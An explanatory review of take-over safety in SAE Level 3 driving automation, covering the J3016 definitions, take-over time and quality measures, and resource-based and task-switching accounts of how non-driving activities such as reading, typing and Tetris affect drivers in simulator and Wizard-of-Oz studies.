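# Non-driving activities, monitoring and take-over safety in SAE Level 3 driving

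## What Level 3 asks of the person in the driver's seat

In SAE Level 3, also called conditional driving automation, a car does all of the driving under set conditions, such as a slow traffic jam on a motorway, but still relies on a person to take over. While those conditions last, the person in the driver's seat can read, type or watch a film. When the conditions are about to end, or when something in the system fails, the car gives a signal and the person has to go back to driving within seconds. A large body of research examines how well people do this and how much it depends on what they were doing when the signal came. Most studies use the term "non-driving-related tasks" for activities such as reading and typing. The plainer term "non-driving activity" covers anything the user does other than driving or watching the drive.

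The levels come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, writes it jointly with the standards body ISO. The April 2021 edition is current, and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) still relies on it in studying how carmakers, officials and drivers use the levels.

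### Who does what

SAE J3016 bases its levels on how the driving task is divided between person and machine. The task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn or signals. It doesn't include choosing the destination or route. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both, while the driver keeps watching the road and corrects the system where necessary. A Level 3 system does the whole task, and the person is responsible only for what SAE calls the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Level 4 systems also handle the fallback, and Level 5 systems do so with no limit on conditions.

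| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Detecting and responding to objects and events | Driver | System | System |
| Fallback | Driver | Fallback-ready user | System |
| The person's part while the system is on | Supervise throughout | Be ready to take over | None (a passenger) |

SAE levels apply to individual driving features, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for open motorways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature for parking. The manufacturer assigns each level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International states that no set of tests could determine the level. The design also determines the user's role. In one of SAE's examples, a person who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a car with a Level 3 feature is still the "fallback-ready user". The Level 3 label is therefore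 not evidence that people can fill that role.

Most people outside the field do not understand the levels well either. SAE wrote J3016 for experts, and Kim and colleagues collect criticism that its middle levels confuse everyone else. They cite Harms and colleagues (2021), who found that 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no Level 3 system had reached the European market. Level 2 systems that let drivers take both hands off the wheel will probably make it harder for them to tell Level 2 from Level 3.

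### One trip

A commuter might have a car with a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams. The commuter drives to the motorway as usual. When traffic thickens, a dashboard symbol shows that the system is available, and the commuter presses a button to switch it on. The car then does the driving task, and the commuter is the fallback-ready user.

Once the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat will most likely pick up a phone. *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles* (Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues, 2020), a review for the UK Department for Transport, describes a simulator study by Burnett, Large and Salanitri (2019) in which 49 people made a half-hour commute on each of five days. They could do what they liked during the roughly 23 minutes of automation. Eighty per cent used a smartphone at some point in the week, and a quarter read a book,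 a magazine or papers. Some moved their seats to relax or to fit a laptop in, and some changed their driving glasses for reading glasses. One person slept on the Wednesday and two on the Friday, though the simulated car lacked the driver monitoring that a real system would need.

When the jam clears, the car sounds the take-over request, the signal that the user must resume driving (called a "request to intervene" by SAE and a "transition demand" in UN rules). A request can also come because the car is nearing the commuter's exit, has reached road works or bad weather, or has a failed sensor. The time between the request and the moment the user must be in control is the time budget. Under J3016, the system has only to keep driving for "at least several seconds". UN Regulation 157, the international rule for systems of this kind, sets a minimum of ten seconds and requires the car to perform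 a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping, if the user does not respond. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Using Task Switching to Explain Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities*, point out that the technical definition does not require such a manoeuvre, so a Level 3 car may or may not be able to bring itself to a safe stop.

The commuter now has to do several things at once: look up, put the phone down, get hands and feet to the controls, take in the traffic, and switch the system off. The commuter is then the driver again, and either drives on or pulls over if the car is no longer fit to continue.

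### Ready without watching

In SAE's words, a Level 3 user "need not supervise" the system while it is on. Supervising means monitoring how the system drives and stepping in when it does something wrong, as a Level 2 driver must always do. A Level 3 user does not have to watch the road or judge whether the car is driving well.

The user must still be receptive to take-over requests and to evident vehicle failures that affect the driving, even when no request accompanies them. In either case, the user must take over "in a timely manner". SAE's example of an evident failure is a front tyre that bursts in stop-and-go traffic, where the user feels the car pull hard to the left and steers it to the shoulder. The user does not have to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror, because the loss is not apparent from the driver's seat and the system can drive without it. Neither duty covers what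 researchers call a silent failure, in which the automation fails without issuing a request or causing anything the user could feel. J3016 assumes that a Level 3 system will detect its own failures and issue a request in time.

J3016 requires a Level 3 user to be receptive, which SAE International distinguishes from monitoring. Its examples are a fire alarm and a ringing telephone, which a person can notice without having watched them. The distinction is reasonable, but where people are looking does not always show whether they are monitoring. Ordinary drivers who look away to tune a radio are still monitoring in SAE's sense, because they look at the road often enough to drive competently. A Level 3 user who glances up from a book every half minute is doing more than J3016 requires, but may still be seeing too little to drive.

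The fire alarm comparison also leaves out what the user has to do after noticing the signal. Someone who hears a fire alarm only has to leave the building, whereas a Level 3 user has to steer a moving car, within seconds, through traffic they were allowed to ignore. J3016 calls for an "appropriate" response and a request early enough to allow one, but it does not specify how a person who has not been watching would know which response is appropriate.

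The dispute over non-driving activities arises because the user doesn't have to supervise the driving but must be ready to take over. Researchers disagree about how the user attends to the activity and the road before a take-over request. On one account, the user does two tasks at once, the activity and some remaining part of driving. On another, the user does only the activity until the request forces a switch. On a third, the user alternates between the activity and the road. These accounts have different practical implications, including whether playing a game that resembles driving helps or hinders the user when the request comes.

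### How researchers study a take-over

Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators, where an experimenter can safely give every participant the same take-over request with the same broken-down lorry ahead. The weakness of this method is that participants know they are in no danger. Kinnear and colleagues raise this caveat about the high levels of trust that people report in simulated systems.

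A Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, a real car in which a hidden driver plays the part of the automation, brings the participant closer to real Level 3 driving. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute has a Volkswagen Caddy with a second steering control in the back, behind a one-way window. The participant sits in front, presses a button to "activate" the system, and turns to a film or a laptop while the hidden driver drives. The deception seems to work. In *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior* (Shi and Bengler, 2022), an experiment with this car, no participant guessed that there was a second driver.

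Researchers use such cars on closed test tracks and on public roads. On a track they can stage a hazard, such as an inflatable car in the lane. Public roads offer real traffic, but researchers cannot responsibly put an obstacle in front of a driver who has just looked up from a film, so road studies mostly measure uneventful take-overs.

### Take-over time

Take-over time is the time from the request until the user resumes control. Researchers all start timing at the request but stop at different points. Shi and Bengler show how much this may matter by comparing their own results with those of nine earlier studies. The table below rearranges their comparison by stopping point. Ranges run from the lowest to the highest mean across a study's conditions.

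| Clock stops at | Setting | Mean take-over time |
|---|---|---|
| First steering movement over 2° | Real car with a driving robot, test track | 1.01–1.29 s |
| Steering over 2° or pedal use past a threshold | Simulator (two studies) | about 1.7–2.8 s |
| First steering or braking | Simulator | 2.30–3.15 s |
| Start of the manoeuvre | Simulator | about 3 s |
| Switching off by pedal, wheel or handle | Simulator | 3.09–5.21 s |
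| Switching off by levers on the wheel | Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, public road | 2.77–5.50 s |
| Button on the wheel | Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, public road | 3.58 s |
| Button on the wheel | Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, test track | 3.62 s |
| Button on the wheel | Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, test track | about 6.1 s |
| Button on the wheel (Shi and Bengler) | Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, test track | 5.17–7.72 s |

The mean take-over times range from about one second to nearly eight. They seem to depend more on when timing stopped than on whether the study used a simulator or a real car. Most of the simulator studies are near the top of the table, among the shorter times, but the shortest come from a real car on a track, where timing stopped at the first movement of the steering wheel. The one simulator study that timed participants until they had switched the system off got longer times than the other simulator studies.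 A single study that measured take-overs on both a public road and a test track found almost no difference between them, with button times of 3.58 and 3.62 seconds.

The stopping point cannot be the whole explanation, though, because take-over times range from 3.58 to 7.72 seconds in the button studies alone. Shi and Bengler attribute their long times to a lack of urgency, since their request came when the car in front pulled away at the end of a staged jam and participants could see no reason to hurry. Kinnear and colleagues likewise found evidence that drivers use all the time available before they take full control, sometimes to finish what they were doing, so a long take-over time may reflect choice rather than difficulty. A statement such as "drivers need three seconds" therefore means very little without the stopping point and the time budget.

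### Take-over quality

Take-over quality is how safely the user drives just after taking over. Researchers measure it by lane keeping, braking, mirror checks or distance to a hazard. Shi and Bengler recorded the strongest sideways and forward or backward accelerations in the half minute after a take-over, reasoning that smooth driving is controlled driving. They also calculated the time to collision when participants had to steer around an inflatable car. This is the number of seconds before the participant's car would have hit the obstacle if it had kept the speed it had when it cleared the lane, so a longer time is safer. Accelerations are harder to interpret, because a hard swerve may be necessary and a driver who has failed to notice a hazard can still drive smoothly.

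A driver can take over quickly but poorly because the first movements of a take-over are the easy ones. In the studies that Kinnear and colleagues reviewed, drivers glanced at the road and moved their hands and feet towards the controls at about the same time, and fairly fast. They then seemed to need a period of readjustment, and could drift across lane lines in the first few seconds. A take-over time measured only to the first touch of the wheel leaves out this period.

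One of Shi and Bengler's participants, a 27-year-old student, was typing on a laptop in the dark and rain, with the seat pushed back and the interior light on, when the take-over request came. The student put the laptop away, took the wheel and pressed the button after 6.21 seconds, slightly faster than the average of 6.78 for people who had been typing. But the student's foot could not reach the accelerator. The student changed lanes to avoid the inflatable car with one hand on the wheel and the other under the seat, pulling it forward, and did not check a side mirror when moving out or back. The interior light stayed on for the rest of the ride. Thirteen of the 28 participants whose videos were clear enough to analyse did something similar at least once. After switching off the automation, they were still moving the seat or turning off the light, or they steered round the obstacle without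 looking at the lane they were entering.

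## The view that the user does two tasks at once

On one view, the student who was typing on a laptop when the take-over request came had already been doing two tasks, typing and staying ready to drive, and the first interfered with the second.

One argument for this view is that a takeover request or a burst tyre can come at any moment, and a Level 3 user has to notice it even when absorbed in a film. Many users also do more than the standard requires. *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving*, a doctoral thesis (Wandtner, 2018), reports a simulator experiment in which eight of 20 drivers said they had kept checking the road while typing, although some of that typing took place while they were driving by hand. Users also have to keep two goals in mind, because they want to finish the message and know that the car may hand the driving back. Both goals take up working memory,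 the small store in which people hold the information they are using.

Researchers still describe the problem this way. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) write that non-driving activities compete for limited mental resources, leaving less for monitoring the road and responding to a take-over request. If this is right, the danger of an activity depends on how much it uses the eyes, hands and memory that driving needs.

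### Several supplies of attention

The theory behind this view comes from Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, traces it to a gap in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 1973 account of attention as a pool of mental effort from which every task draws. If all tasks drew only on that pool, making one task harder would always hurt the other. Wickens reviewed more than 50 experiments in which people did two things at once, and found that making one task harder sometimes did not hurt the other when the two used different kinds of processing. He concluded that people have several such pools, which he calls resources, and he now separates them along four dimensions.

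- **Stages.** Perceiving and thinking share one supply. Choosing and carrying out an action use another.
- **Codes.** A driver judging a gap in traffic thinks spatially, while a person reading an email thinks in words.
- **Modalities.** Seeing and hearing use different supplies.
- **Visual channels.** Focal vision is the sharp sight, mostly at the centre of the gaze, that reading needs. Ambient vision covers the whole field of view and picks up movement and direction, which is why drivers can glance down at the radio and still hold their lane.

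Two tasks interfere more when they are harder and when they share more mental resources. Reading and watching the road both need focal vision, so the user has to look away from the road to read. A podcast leaves the eyes free but still interferes with watching the road, because hearing and seeing both belong to the perceptual stage, and following a story and following the traffic both take thought. Which task suffers depends on how people divide their effort between them.

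### A tablet and a podcast, in numbers

Horrey and Wickens (2003), in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control*, turned the theory into a calculation that a designer can do on paper. Each task gets a score for every resource, with 0 for no use, 1 for some use and 2 or more for heavy use. The sum of both tasks' scores is the demand. A grid called the conflict matrix then gives a conflict value for every pairing of resources. The value is 0.8 for most resources paired with themselves and 1.0 for two spoken replies, which nobody can give at once. It is never below 0.2, because doing two tasks together always causes some interference. A pairing's value counts in full whenever both tasks use the resources in it, however heavily. The predicted interference is the demand plus the sum of the conflict values that count.

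On this view, a Level 3 user who reads on a tablet or listens to a podcast while watching the road is doing two tasks at once. Horrey and Wickens score driving on a straight rural road as 1 each for focal vision, ambient vision, spatial thinking and manual response, a total of 4. A user who only watches the road does not steer, so the manual response is removed and the total is 3.

The closest scored task to the reading is reading a phone number off a display near the middle of the dashboard and saying it aloud, which has scores of 2 for focal vision, 1 for verbal thinking and 1 for speech. Silent reading needs no speech, which leaves 3. The closest scored task to the podcast is hearing a phone number over the car's speakers and repeating it, which has scores of 2 each for hearing words, verbal thinking and speech. A podcast listener says nothing and does not have to hold ten digits in mind,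 so I removed the speech score and lowered verbal thinking to 1, which also gives 3. The lowered score is a judgement, not a published value.

Both pairings now have a demand of 6, so the difference between them must come from the conflict costs. Horrey and Wickens print only half of the matrix, so the table treats the other half as its mirror image.

| Watching the road uses | Reading: focal vision | Reading: verbal thinking | Podcast: hearing words | Podcast: verbal thinking |
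|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal vision | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Ambient vision | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Spatial thinking | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Reading has a conflict score of 3.9 and the podcast 3.3, so the totals are 9.9 and 9.3. Reading scores worse, and two-thirds of the gap comes from the page and the road competing for focal vision. The totals only rank the pairings and cannot be converted into seconds or crashes. They are sums of raw scores. Horrey and Wickens rescale both component scores to run from 0 to 1 across all the pairings they compare, but with only two pairings, rescaling would stretch any difference to the maximum.

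The ranking also depends on how demand is scored. If the podcast keeps the published score of 2 for verbal thinking, its demand rises to 7 and its total to 10.3, worse than reading. Horrey and Wickens acknowledge that setting the scores takes some expertise, and Wickens had already listed the coding of demand as an open challenge in *Multiple resources and performance prediction* (2002). In 2008, Wickens describes a simpler version that depends less on such choices. It rates each task 0, 1 or 2 for difficulty and adds a point for every dimension on which the two overlap. If both tasks are easy (1 each), reading while watching the road scores 5, because the two share a stage, a modality and a visual channel. The podcast scores 3 because it shares only the stage.

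Horrey and Wickens tested the calculation on 25 people who drove by hand in a simulator, on three kinds of road, while dealing with phone numbers that they saw or heard. The predictions accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in how much longer people took to answer with the number. They also accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how much later people reacted to hazards, although that figure rests on only three averaged points. For lane keeping, they accounted for 2 per cent. Horrey and Wickens think the drivers maintained their steering at the expense of the other tasks.

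More recently, *A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference in VR* (El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment in which 39 people followed a moving target in virtual reality while doing a task with digits. Predictions improved when the model included conflict between the tasks as well as their demand, and also when it added a penalty for the visual angle between them. This suggests that a phone on the lap should interfere more with watching the road than a display near the windscreen. But neither experiment took place in an automated car.

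### From theory to Level 3

Wandtner, who wrote the thesis while working at the carmaker Opel, applied the theory to Level 3. The predictions assume a take-over request that nobody could overlook, and they compare each activity with being alert and having nothing else to do. Wandtner expected little harm from an activity that uses only hearing and speech, unless it takes a lot of thought. Reading should do medium to high harm, because the user looks back at the road late and understands the traffic even later. Typing should delay the hands as well. Typing on a handheld device should be worst, because the user also has to find somewhere to put it.

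The theory also implies that an activity resembling driving should do the most harm, since it overlaps with driving on every dimension. If the user plays a driving game on the tablet, with demands of 2 for focal vision, as in reading, and 1 each for spatial thinking and a manual response, as in real driving, the conflict with watching the road rises from 3.9 to 5.3. Using the hands accounts for 1.2 points of the increase, while swapping verbal for spatial thinking adds only 0.2, or 0.4 once the user is steering. So the theory does make the game the worst choice, but with these published values it would not be much worse than a verbal activity that uses the hands as much. Vogelpohl and colleagues (2016), whom Wandtner cites, found no difference in take-over time between playing Tetris and reading the news.

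### Typing, talking and a blocked lane

Wandtner ran four experiments in a moving-base simulator in Würzburg, with an automated car that kept to 120 km/h on a motorway. The second is the cleanest test of the theory. Thirty drivers repeated short sentences of five or six words. They heard each sentence and said it, read it and said it, typed it on a tablet fixed to the centre console, or typed it on a handheld tablet. In a fifth condition they did nothing. Behind a hilltop and in a bend, broken-down cars blocked the lane while a line of overtaking traffic filled the other. The request to take over came six seconds before impact, and a driver who had not braked hard within four seconds would crash.

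Drivers took longest to touch the wheel when they were holding the tablet. When they typed on the fixed tablet, they were no slower than when they read aloud. Thirteen of the 30 drivers never put the handheld tablet away and took over with one hand. Nine braked before their hands were back on the wheel.

Braking time matters more for avoiding a crash, and here the differences were smaller. They were significant across the five conditions overall, but no single pair of conditions differed reliably. Drivers holding the tablet braked 0.45 seconds later on average than drivers who were listening and speaking. Two further experiments gave gaps of 0.2 and 0.38 seconds. At 120 km/h, the average of the three gaps adds about 11 metres to the stopping distance. The gaps were larger at the 90th percentile of braking time, at 1.30, 0.52 and 1.81 seconds.

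The table shows the number of crashes in the 30 take-overs of each condition. It also shows how drivers used the activity after the take-over request, for the 15 who still had access to it. The car switched it off for the other 15.

| Activity | Dropped it | Paused, then resumed while driving | Carried on throughout | Crashes (30 take-overs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4 |
| Hear and speak | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
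| Read and speak | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Type, fixed tablet | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Type, tablet in hand | 11 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The crashes fit the theory, except that drivers with nothing to do crashed more often than drivers who were listening and speaking, and 20 crashes are too few to separate the conditions statistically. More than half of the crashes happened the first time a driver met the blocked lane. Since every driver met it five times, the averages probably understate how badly a surprised driver would respond. Drivers seemed to know which activities were dangerous, because they gave up the worst one most readily. When the activity was switched off for them, they put their hands on the wheel sooner, but they braked no earlier and about as many crashed.

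The third and fourth experiments tested whether the harm comes from occupying the eyes and hands or just from mental effort. In the third, 14 drivers typed sentences on a handheld tablet, and in a harder version they had to put the letters of every word in alphabetical order. The extra thinking did not delay their hands. Mean braking time rose from 2.24 to 2.52 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few drivers. In the fourth, Wandtner made the spoken sentences longer until drivers rated both activities as equally demanding mentally. When their lane ended at road works without advance notice, drivers who had been typing still finished the lane change 0.6 seconds later than those who had been speaking, and braked harder.

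In a simulator study of semi-automated driving, where the driver has to keep watching, Azimi and colleagues found that whether the hazard was a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle affected how people took over more than whether they were holding a conversation or a memory load. A conversation leaves the eyes and hands free, so the theory would lead one to expect a small effect.

### Knowing that a take-over is coming

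In Wandtner's first experiment, 20 people drove a route that alternated between manual and automated stretches. They could accept or refuse each typing task, and they earned a few cents for every sentence they finished. They accepted nearly 10 of the 11 tasks in automated driving but only about 3 of 11 in manual driving. Half of them had a display showing where the automated stretches would end, and these drivers refused tasks that would run into a take-over more often than other tasks. The drivers without the display, who had little information about when a take-over would come, did not.

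The display had a modest effect. Of the ten drivers who had it, ten, seven, five and seven accepted the four badly timed tasks, respectively. Drivers who had started typing continued after the take-over request in 65 per cent of cases with the display and 76 per cent without it, but this difference was not reliable. The request came eight seconds before a sharp bend with no other traffic, and the tablet set the pace of the typing. The payment must have encouraged drivers to finish.

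In the fourth experiment, with 36 drivers, the car could announce some take-overs in advance. A screen showed each of these two and a half minutes ahead. A third of the drivers got no other advance notice, and about 40 per cent of them were still typing when the take-over request sounded before the blocked lane. The others also heard a spoken notice a minute ahead, and half of them had stopped typing within 15 seconds of it. One group heard the notice again after half a minute if they were still typing, and everyone in it had stopped by about 20 seconds before the end of the automated stretch. When the activity was listening and speaking, more than half of all the drivers continued it through the take-over. So people do drop an activity for a take-over they can foresee if something reminds them, but they do so much more often when typing than when talking.

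### Is there a second task before the request?

The main objection to this view is that a Level 3 user who is reading is not driving. Wickens's theory explains what happens when people do two tasks at once, but the car does all of the driving until the take-over request, so the reading has nothing to interfere with. In the theory's calculation, the driving scores and the conflict are then zero, and only the activity's own demand remains.

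Wickens's own account supports the objection. He distinguishes situations in which people have capacity to spare from those in which their tasks demand more than they have, and holds that the theory matters mainly in the second. A person reading in a car that drives itself is probably far from overload. In the fourth experiment, drivers hardly looked at the road during the first two minutes of typing, which does not suggest that they were struggling to do both.

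Wandtner acknowledged the difficulty but argued that researchers had already applied the theory to interruptions, where one task follows another, and that the mental mechanisms are similar. That is a reason to try the theory at Level 3, but it does not show that drivers do two tasks at once before the request, when they may have only one. One of Wandtner's results suggests that much of the harm comes after the request, when drivers who keep typing do have two tasks. In the first experiment, the car's position in the lane varied by 0.20 metres when drivers had no typing to do, by 0.23 metres when they stopped typing at the request, and by 0.44 metres when they kept typing through the bend. These are rough figures from a comparison that Wandtner made after the fact, and drivers who keep typing may differ from those who stop.

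The reply is that staying ready to take over is itself a demand on the user. Six of the ten drivers with the display said that before accepting a sentence, they had weighed its length against the distance left. They were planning around the driving while the car was doing it, and planning takes working memory. A user who listens for the take-over request, or remembers to keep the tablet light and the seat forward, is doing something similar.

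This view seems right but incomplete, because which activity is worse depends on what the user must do to stay ready. If the user must watch the road, the tablet is worse, as in the worked example. But J3016 requires the user to be receptive, not to watch the road, and a user waiting for a spoken request mainly needs to listen. The conflict matrix gives a value of 0.8 for hearing words while listening to other words and 0.4 for hearing words while reading, so the podcast would be riskier than the tablet.

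Wandtner's experiments cannot show whether staying ready to take over uses up working memory, because the take-over requests were hard to miss and every driver had to be ready in every condition, including the one without a non-driving activity. If it does, a Level 3 user should read a text more slowly, or remember less of it, than a passenger in a Level 4 car. None of the four experiments included such a passenger.

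## The view that the user does one task and then switches

A Level 3 user who is reading while the car drives may have only one task, and Shi and Bengler build a different account on this point. Up to Level 2, texting always happens alongside driving, but at Level 3 it can be the user's main or only task until the car asks for help. On their account, the harm must then come mostly from the switch. In a companion paper, *Using Task Switching to Explain Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities on Takeover* (2022), they note that other researchers describe the take-over as a switch between tasks but still explain it with theories about doing two tasks at once, usually Wickens's.

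### What a switch costs

Psychologists have studied task switching since at least 1927, when Arthur Jersild gave people columns of numbers. Some people added 6 to every number, while others alternated between adding 6 and subtracting 3. Alternating took longer. This is an example of a switch cost, the extra time and errors when a person changes task instead of repeating the same one. The psychologist Stephen Monsell reports in his 2003 review, *Task switching*, that a chance to prepare reduces the cost but does not remove it.

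Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans (2001), in *Executive Control of Cognitive Processes in Task Switching*, calculate the time each switch adds by subtracting the average time for two single-task lists from the time for an alternating list, then dividing by the number of switches. Suppose someone needs 20 seconds to add 6 to each of 25 numbers, 24 seconds to subtract 3 from each, and 34 seconds to alternate between the two. The alternating list contains 24 switches, so each one adds (34 − 22) / 24, or half a second. In the experiments that Rubinstein and colleagues review, the added time per switch ranges from almost nothing to about 1.1 seconds.

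Those experiments also show what makes switching slower. Jersild's participants lost more time per switch when the sums were harder. Spector and Biederman (1976) printed "+3" or "−3" beside each number, so people no longer had to remember which sum came next, and they lost less time. Rogers and Monsell (1995) found that people prepared during the pause before the next task if they could predict how long the pause would be. Even after a 1.2-second pause they still lost some time, but only on the first response after the switch.

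### Five stages

Rubinstein and colleagues explain these results with a model in which a person doing any task identifies the stimulus, selects a response and produces a movement. Switching tasks adds two more stages. In goal shifting, the person replaces the old goal in working memory with the new one. In rule activation, the person enables the rules of the new task and disables those of the old. A rule is an instruction such as "if the goal is to sort by colour and the card is red, press the right-hand key".

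Each stage begins only when the previous one ends, so their durations add up. People can shift goals before the new task's first stimulus appears if they know which task is coming and have time, but rule activation usually has to wait until they have identified that stimulus. In four experiments with sorting tasks and arithmetic, complicated rules increased the time lost in switching, and cues about the next task reduced it. Neither effect changed the size of the other, which Rubinstein and colleagues take as a sign that the rules and the cues act on separate stages.

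Shi and Bengler apply this model to the take-over, treating the request as the signal to switch. The student who was typing on a laptop when the request came is an example, although matching the student's movements to the stages is partly guesswork.

1. Goal shifting. Every Level 3 user knows that the next task will be driving, so the student could have begun this stage early. In any case the student broke off typing quickly.
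2. Stimulus identification. The student glanced at the dashboard symbol and the road, looked away to put the laptop in a box on the passenger seat, and then looked at the wheel, the symbol and the road again. The student probably had to gather most of what there was to know about the traffic in that second look.
3. Rule activation. The rules for typing a summary have to give way to rules such as "if the car ahead slows, brake" and "before changing lanes, check the mirror". The student changed lanes twice without looking at a side mirror. Perhaps that rule was not yet active, but someone struggling with a seat may skip the mirror anyway.
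4. Response selection. The student decided to pass the obstacle on the left.
5. Movement. The student steered with one hand while the other pulled the seat forward.

The model covers only the mental part of the switch. Participants in the laboratory experiments did not have to stow anything or move a seat before responding. Shi and Bengler assume that the physical switch adds to the mental one, and the student was still making the physical switch after the button press that stopped the timer.

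### Why a game like driving should help

On this account, an activity can ease the switch in two ways. First, it can leave the user free to start some stages of driving early. A user listening to an audiobook can watch the road, notice a slowing lorry and decide what to do before any request, so that only the movement remains. Second, if two activities leave equally little room for an early start, the one whose demands are more like those of driving should be easier to switch from. The doctoral thesis *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation* (Shi, 2024) recommends checking activities in that order.

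One reason to expect similarity between the two tasks to help is the modality-shift effect. Spence, Nicholls and Driver (2001) found that people respond faster to a signal when the previous one reached them through the same sense, whether sight, hearing or touch. But a user in a car always sees something, so sorting activities by sense does little to distinguish them. Shi and Bengler instead compare activities by the parts of working memory they occupy and the responses they require. They follow Alan Baddeley, who distinguishes a store for words and sounds, a store for what people see and where things are, and a "central executive" that keeps actions in line with goals. They split the second store in two because later research suggests that people handle sights and positions separately.

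| Demand | Driving | Tetris | Reading and typing a summary | Watching a film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spatial information | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Words and sounds | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Central executive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Movement in response | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What is on view dictates when to respond | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What is on view dictates how to respond | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

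Tetris matches driving on all seven rows, reading and typing match it on four, and the film matches it on one. Shi and Bengler therefore predicted the shortest take-over times and the safest driving after Tetris. The resource account predicts the opposite for an activity that resembles driving, though both accounts treat the audiobook as fairly harmless.

This use of the modality-shift effect is weakly justified. Spence and colleagues measured a change of sense between one signal and the next, and moving to the road from either Tetris or a text involves no such change. The take-over request in the experiment was a tone with a symbol on the display. Someone watching a documentary was probably already listening when the tone sounded, so a strict reading of the effect might even favour the film.

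In the stage model, similar tasks are not necessarily easier to switch between. Rubinstein and colleagues review experiments by Allport, Styles and Hsieh (1994) in which switching between similar tasks was harder. When people alternated between reading colour words and judging the size of digits, the time lost in switching almost disappeared with practice. They lost much more time when they alternated between reading colour words and naming the ink of colour words, which are far more alike. Allport and colleagues concluded that the old task's rules stay partly active and interfere most when the two tasks share stimuli and responses. In the stage model, this interference would lengthen rule activation, because the old rules are harder to disable.

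Shi relies on other laboratory work, in which people switched faster between tasks that used the same kind of attention or response, and acknowledges that psychologists disagree about what makes two tasks similar. The findings may be compatible, because similarity seems to slow switching when the same stimulus calls for a different response in each task, as a coloured word does, and Tetris and driving do not share such stimuli. The prediction about Tetris is therefore reasonable, but it depends on this assumption about similarity as well as on the stage model.

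### Pooling the earlier experiments

Before testing the prediction on a track, Shi and Bengler looked for evidence of it in other researchers' data (*Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, 2022). They last searched for studies in January 2020 and kept only those in which a Level 3 system drove until a person took over and continued by hand, and in which the researchers compared one activity with another or with a control condition. For every comparison they calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between two mean take-over times divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual times vary. They then averaged these values, adjusting for the fact that many came from the same participants.

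| What lengthened the take-over time | Studies | Comparisons | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing something active, compared with monitoring | 12 | 54 | 0.663 |
| Having to put something away | 11 | 47 | 0.625 |
| An activity that needs the eyes | 9 | 36 | 0.326 |
| An activity that makes demands unlike those of driving | 22 | 129 | 0.096 |

All four effects are statistically significant, but the last is tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Shi calls it a promising start, since none of the earlier researchers had set out to vary similarity. That is fair, but with an effect this small, a car designer would gain far more from providing a good place to put a laptop than from choosing which games to offer.

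The result for visual activities fits both accounts. Shi also objects that the experiments behind it usually compare a visual activity with listening, which leaves people free to look at the road. Listeners may take over faster because seeing the road helps, rather than because looking at a screen does harm. To separate the two effects, experimenters would have to block the view of the road in both conditions. The pooled figures also cover only take-over time, because too few researchers had reported take-over quality systematically.

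### Three rides in a staged traffic jam

Shi and Bengler ran an experiment in February 2020 on an oval test track near Aachen, which has three lanes like a German motorway. The 36 participants, 15 women and 21 men with an average age of 42, sat at the wheel of the institute's Wizard-of-Oz vehicle. Half came by day and half between eight and eleven at night, some in fog or snow. A second car drove ahead and followed a script, so every participant experienced the same traffic jam at up to 60 km/h.

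Each participant took three rides of about 15 minutes. They played Tetris on one, watched a nature documentary on another, and read a text and typed a summary of it on the other, in varying order. At the end of each ride, the car in front pulled away, the take-over request sounded, and the participant took over by pressing a button on the wheel. On the last ride, the car in front then swerved aside and revealed an inflatable car in the lane. At a steady 60 km/h, the participant would have reached it at least ten seconds after the request.

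| | Tetris | Film | Reading and typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Tablet | Laptop | Laptop |
| Mean take-over time, main analysis | 5.66 s | 6.76 s | 6.84 s |
| Longest take-over time | 10.60 s | 11.94 s | 14.63 s |
| Take-overs longer than ten seconds | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean of the strongest forward acceleration | 0.65 m/s² | 0.81 m/s² | 0.87 m/s² |

Participants took over about 1.1 seconds sooner after Tetris than after the other two activities (p = 0.003). Take-over times after the film and the typing were indistinguishable. Shi and Bengler lost 14 of the 108 take-over times to technical faults, and the main analysis seems to rest on the 26 people with a complete set. When they adjusted for how many kilometres each person drives in a year, the difference between Tetris and the other two activities was no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.096), but the overall effect of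 the activity still was (p = 0.043).

Five of the 36 people exceeded the ten-second minimum of UN Regulation 157 at least once, for a total of eight times. By then, a real car might have begun a minimum risk manoeuvre, but the hidden driver kept driving until the participant pressed the button.

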